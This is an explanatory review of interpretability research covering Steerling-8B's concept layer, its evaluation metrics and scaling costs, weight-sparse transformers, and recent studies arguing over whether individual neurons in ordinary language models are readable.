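Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in hidden words within a block of text instead of always predicting the next word. Its concept layer splits the network's internal state, a long list of numbers, into known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual, so the model's word scores split exactly into the same three parts.

The known part adds up one learned direction for each labelled concept, multiplied by how active that concept is. The unknown part does the same with about 100,000 directions that have no label. The layer then computes

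residual = state − known part − unknown part

so the three parts must add up to the original state. They would do so even if every concept direction were random. The final step from state to word scores is linear, which makes each part's contribution to a score exact too. But this exactness comes from the subtraction, so it is no evidence that the labels are true.

The split between concepts and residual gets its meaning from training, which rewards the model for activating the concepts in the labels and drops the residual at random to keep the model from relying on it too much. Madsen and colleagues also tried removing the residual altogether, but they kept it because the model lost too much capability without it.

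They measure how much of a word's score comes from concepts:

concept share = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

The finished base model averages 87.6%. This figure includes both known and unknown concepts, and the main results do not report them separately, so the known concepts could account for 80 of those percentage points or only 8.

The unknown part is probably large. The labels describe the topic or tone of a passage of about 150 tokens (words or pieces of words), which helps a model choose between "olive" and "goal" but not decide whether "of" should follow "because". This grammar has to come mostly from the unknown part, which learns to reproduce whatever the correct labels leave out. For any one word, the model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts, so up to four-fifths of the concepts in a complete explanation have no name.

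The concept share can also look high because contributions cancel. Suppose the known part adds 6 to a word's score, the unknown part subtracts 5 and the residual adds 1. The residual then supplies half of the total score of 2, but the formula gives the concepts a share of 11/12, or 92%.

### Are the labels true?

To check whether the model detects the right concepts, Madsen and colleagues compare its predictions with the smaller network's labels on held-out text. The average cross-entropy loss is 0.002, which sounds excellent. But the smaller network assigned only about eight of the 33,732 labels to each passage in its own held-out test. Suppose a model ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8/33,732. Its loss would be

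p × ln(1/p) + (1 − p) × ln(1/(1 − p)) ≈ 0.002, with p = 8/33,732

If the pretraining passages have about as many labels, readers cannot tell from the published figure whether the model detects concepts well or not at all. The figure is even less informative about rare concepts. Failing to detect a concept that occurs in one passage in 100,000 would raise the average by less than 0.00000001.

The labels also don't tell the model which words express a concept. In pretraining, the model estimates the chance that a passage contains a concept from its activations k₁, k₂ and so on at the scored tokens:

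chance = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − k_T)

One activation of 0.95 satisfies this formula, but so do 150 activations of 0.02. The model can therefore match a passage's label while spreading the concept over unrelated words. Adding up contributions over a whole passage, as Guide Labs does in its explanations, partly avoids this problem but gives the reader less detail.

In a better test, a language model rated how well each concept's label fits the words that the concept's direction makes more likely. The average rating at the end of pretraining was 3.73 out of 5. Pretraining does not directly reward this match, so the score is evidence that many labels describe their concepts' effects on the output. The average of 3.77 after mid-training, a shorter second stage, adds little, because mid-training included exercises that reward the model for producing a concept's typical words. Neither score measures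 when a concept becomes active, so the "Mediterranean cuisine" concept could make "olive" and "feta" more likely, as it should, and still be active in passages about soap.

A label can also be accurate but incomplete, because of leakage. In pretraining, Madsen and colleagues often replaced the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels before computing the output, which keeps the output from using extra information in the predictions. They phased this out during mid-training so that the model would learn to use its own predictions, but they acknowledge that relying on predicted concepts lets training push extra information into them. A penalty discourages overlap between the known and unknown parts, but it detects only linear overlap, and they report that overlap increased again after instruction tuning. None of their four readability measures checks whether a known concept carries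 more information about the output than its label does.

### What the concept layer costs

Madsen and colleagues measured the cost by training small models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of compute. They did this for diffusion models and for ordinary models that predict the next word. A given amount of compute can pay for a large model trained on little text or a small model trained on a lot, so they tried several sizes at each of four compute budgets. They then fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each budget:

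lowest loss = a × (compute)^α

A more negative α means that loss falls faster. The table converts their fitted values into the effect of ten times as much compute.

| Type of model | Fall in loss without the layer | Fall in loss with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | 11.5% | 15.3% |

They conclude that the layer raises loss by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. The results support the claim that the increase did not grow over the range tested. They fit less well with a fixed increase, because if loss really falls faster with scale in models with the layer, the gap shrinks and these models eventually have the lower loss. Madsen and colleagues think the steeper fall is partly an artefact. The concept library is the same size in every model, so it accounts for about 89% of the parameters when the rest of the network has 10 million,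 compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest models with the layer are therefore unusually inefficient, which makes improvement with scale look faster.

A similar problem affects a second formula, which estimates the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. For next-word models, the estimate is 1.86 without the layer (90% interval 1.52 to 1.93) and 1.19 with it (0.49 to 1.59). It is hard to believe that adding named concepts would lower the remaining loss by more than a third, so these fits are a poor guide to how the layer would affect loss in much larger models.

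The small models forecast Steerling-8B's loss reasonably well, at 2.61 compared with an actual 2.72. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, was 12% higher than forecast. But this forecast used only models with the concept layer. Measuring how much the concept layer hurts performance at full size would require training an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model on the same text with the same compute. The paper instead compares Steerling-8B with other developers' models from 2023 to early 2025.

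| Model | Base model, average of seven benchmarks | Instruction-tuned model, average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B is not at parity with these six peers by any usual margin. Madsen and colleagues describe the base model as within about 10% of them on average. The peers average 57.8, and the base model trails by 6.2 points, or 11%. It beats the two weakest but trails the strongest by almost 16 points. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, Steerling-8B trails the peers' average by 11.8 points, or 26%, on a partly different set of benchmarks.

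The concept layer can't fairly be blamed for the whole gap, because the peer models used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Guide Labs also made some mistakes unrelated to concepts. For much of pretraining, it hid so many words that the model had little context to learn from, and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell during the second half of the run. The training text also contained too little mathematics and code. Mid-training corrected much of this and raised the MMLU score from 29.8% to 46.4%. A well-run project might lose far less accuracy than Steerling-8B did, but nobody can say how much less without an ordinary model trained the same way for comparison.

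The paper's more surprising claim is that larger models are easier to read. All four readability measures improved with compute in the small models, although model size and training compute only partly explained them. At full size, the concept share and the match between labels and words were slightly below forecasts based on compute. The overlap between the known and unknown parts, where lower is better, was 1.55. This was better than the 2.16 predicted by a curve based on compute alone, but much worse than the 0.62 predicted by a curve that treated model size and training data separately and fitted the small models more closely.

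### Rare concepts and unusual text

The match between labels and words improved mainly with the amount of training text. If that is because a concept needs many examples, rare concepts will be the last to get reliable labels. Madsen and colleagues found evidence consistent with this when they tested steering, which adds a concept's direction to the model's internal state to bring out that concept in the text. Roughly a third of the 72 random concepts they tested near the end of pretraining never became active in the concept layer, however strongly they steered. They associate this failure with less frequent concepts.

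Their explanation is that nobody had trained the model to respond to added directions. This is plausible, so the same concepts might still activate properly in natural text. After the researchers added steering exercises to mid-training, the average score for how clearly a concept appeared in the output rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. They do not break the new score down by how common the concepts are, so it is unclear how many rare ones still fail. Steering was also no better overall than describing the concept in the prompt. Prompting before mid-training had a combined score for concept and fluency of 1.16, compared with 1.15 for steering afterwards.

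Steerling-8B does have an advantage with prompts that have missing words. An analyst can test which words of a prompt mattered by removing them and comparing the model's outputs. Prompts with gaps are unusual for an ordinary next-word model, so its output may change because there is a gap, not because those particular words mattered. Steerling-8B saw text with hidden words throughout its training, so the comparison better shows which words mattered.

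The main evaluations otherwise use standard benchmarks and text like the training data. They don't test whether the concept labels stay accurate on kinds of writing missing from Atlas, or whether an attacker could reword a passage to remove a concept from the explanation without changing the output. Attacks of that kind worked on more than half of bird concepts in ordinary concept bottleneck models. Steerling-8B also gets its concepts from an opaque network, so there is no reason to assume it is immune.

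### Networks with almost no connections

Weight-sparse transformers address the opaque part directly. Gao and colleagues start with a network in which every weight can be used. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they keep. Each neuron can then receive signals from only a few others, so training favors keeping each idea in one place.

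To see whether this works, they wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a piece of Python text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do it with every other part frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, which is good evidence that the network uses it.

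An interpretable model that matches a black box's loss may still need more compute. At a fixed total size, making a network sparser makes it easier to read but less capable. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but computers run such networks very inefficiently. Gao and colleagues write that these sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping circuits readable. By comparison, Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters.

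Reading circuits is also slow. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three they examined closely, which they chose because they looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests whether single weights can be understood without first choosing a task, which would help with the part of the network that no circuit covers. The circuits give some reason for hope, because the four main components for closing quotations have only 41 connections to the rest of the network. The task uses nine of these, and a person could trace the others too. But some components that have one clear meaning in a task respond to other things elsewhere in the training data, so an interpretation based on the task's examples can be wrong for the rest of the data.

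The bracket circuit is the best example of a language model readable enough for us to predict how it will fail. Because it averages its signal for open brackets across tokens, it can misclassify long lists. Suppose a short flat list has one open bracket in ten tokens, an average of 0.1, and a short nested list has two in ten, an average of 0.2. A cut-off of 0.15 separates them. But a nested list of 40 tokens with two open brackets has an average of only 0.05, so the model treats it as flat.

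Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then confirmed it in the full model. The same attack also worked on ordinary networks of similar capability, so sparsity didn't make the model more robust to it, but it let people find a weakness that the black boxes shared. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, with a small model and a task that has an obvious right answer.

The researchers also tried to apply the method to existing networks. They trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with translators that convert internal values from one to the other. The early results were promising, but a sparse network used this way is a separate model that explains a black box afterwards, so someone would still have to check that the two behave alike on rare inputs.

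### Reading ordinary neurons

There would be less need for these constraints if ordinary networks were already readable. Each neuron in a language model produces a single number, its activation, and for years most researchers thought neurons responded to too many unrelated things to be studied one by one. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks have more concepts than neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons.

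Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this explanation was mostly wrong and that people can now understand most neurons in even the largest models. Cammarata, who calls the essay a working hypothesis, attributes much of the old confusion to flaws in early image networks and weak research tools.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model with 35 billion parameters. The model is a mixture of experts, so it sends each token through only some of its blocks of neurons. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks, loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what caused each neuron to activate and what used its output. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others, but some had several unrelated roles.

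AI agents ran experiments and wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. A second model could use a description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions could also be used to write new passages that activated a neuron more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description, they undid 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired.

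Anthropic's evidence concerns how neurons affect the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates in two seemingly unrelated contexts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and adds the word "John" in both. An automatically written description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention "John", so a reader relying on it would not know what the neuron does.

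These findings narrow the contrast between interpretable models and black boxes. If an ordinary model's neurons are readable, developers get some transparency without losing any accuracy. The neuron descriptions are still post-hoc explanations, because developers have to write them afterwards with separate methods. Steerling-8B's labelled concepts are part of its computation, and the labels existed before the model, but researchers have tested their accuracy only indirectly, as with the neuron descriptions. Both kinds of explanation are therefore partial, and no study has compared how often each is wrong on the same unusual text.

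Scale also makes ordinary networks harder to read in one respect. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss may rise by at most 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. Both shares are well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues had to keep in Qwen, so their single model may not be typical. Even with a perfect description of every neuron, someone tracing one prediction would have far more to read in a large model.

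A small rise in average loss can also come with large errors on a few inputs, as it does in pruned image networks. Suppose a model's average loss is 2, so that a rise of 2.9% adds 0.058. If the whole rise came from 1% of the tokens, the loss on each of them would go up by 5.8, making the probability the model gives the correct token about 330 times lower. The weak activations that researchers switch off might be the ones that matter for rare text, and an average over ordinary text cannot rule this out.

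The descriptions have a similar weakness. A test against random text is fairly easy, because most random passages have nothing to do with the neuron. Suppose a neuron activates strongly in one passage in 100, and the model using its description correctly classifies 95% of the passages that activate it strongly and 95% of those that don't. Only 16% of the passages the model picks out would then activate the neuron strongly. Tigges and colleagues also find that descriptions are most precise for a neuron's strongest activations. These have the most influence on average, but an unusual input may produce only weaker ones.

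In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) responds to the Goodfire work by recalling that this kind of research was originally meant, in part, to anticipate how models will behave in unexpected situations. The choice of text used to study a neuron is therefore very important. Tigges and colleagues discuss a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare second role connected with tornadoes. Suppose one in 100 of its strong activations involves a tornado. The description "Colorado" would be right 99% of the time, and a random sample of 50 strong activations would have about a 60% chance of containing no tornadoes. Someone who switched off the neuron to stop a model from mentioning Colorado might then unknowingly change what it says about tornadoes. A sample drawn from storm reports would probably reveal the second role, but only someone who already suspected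 it would think to look there.
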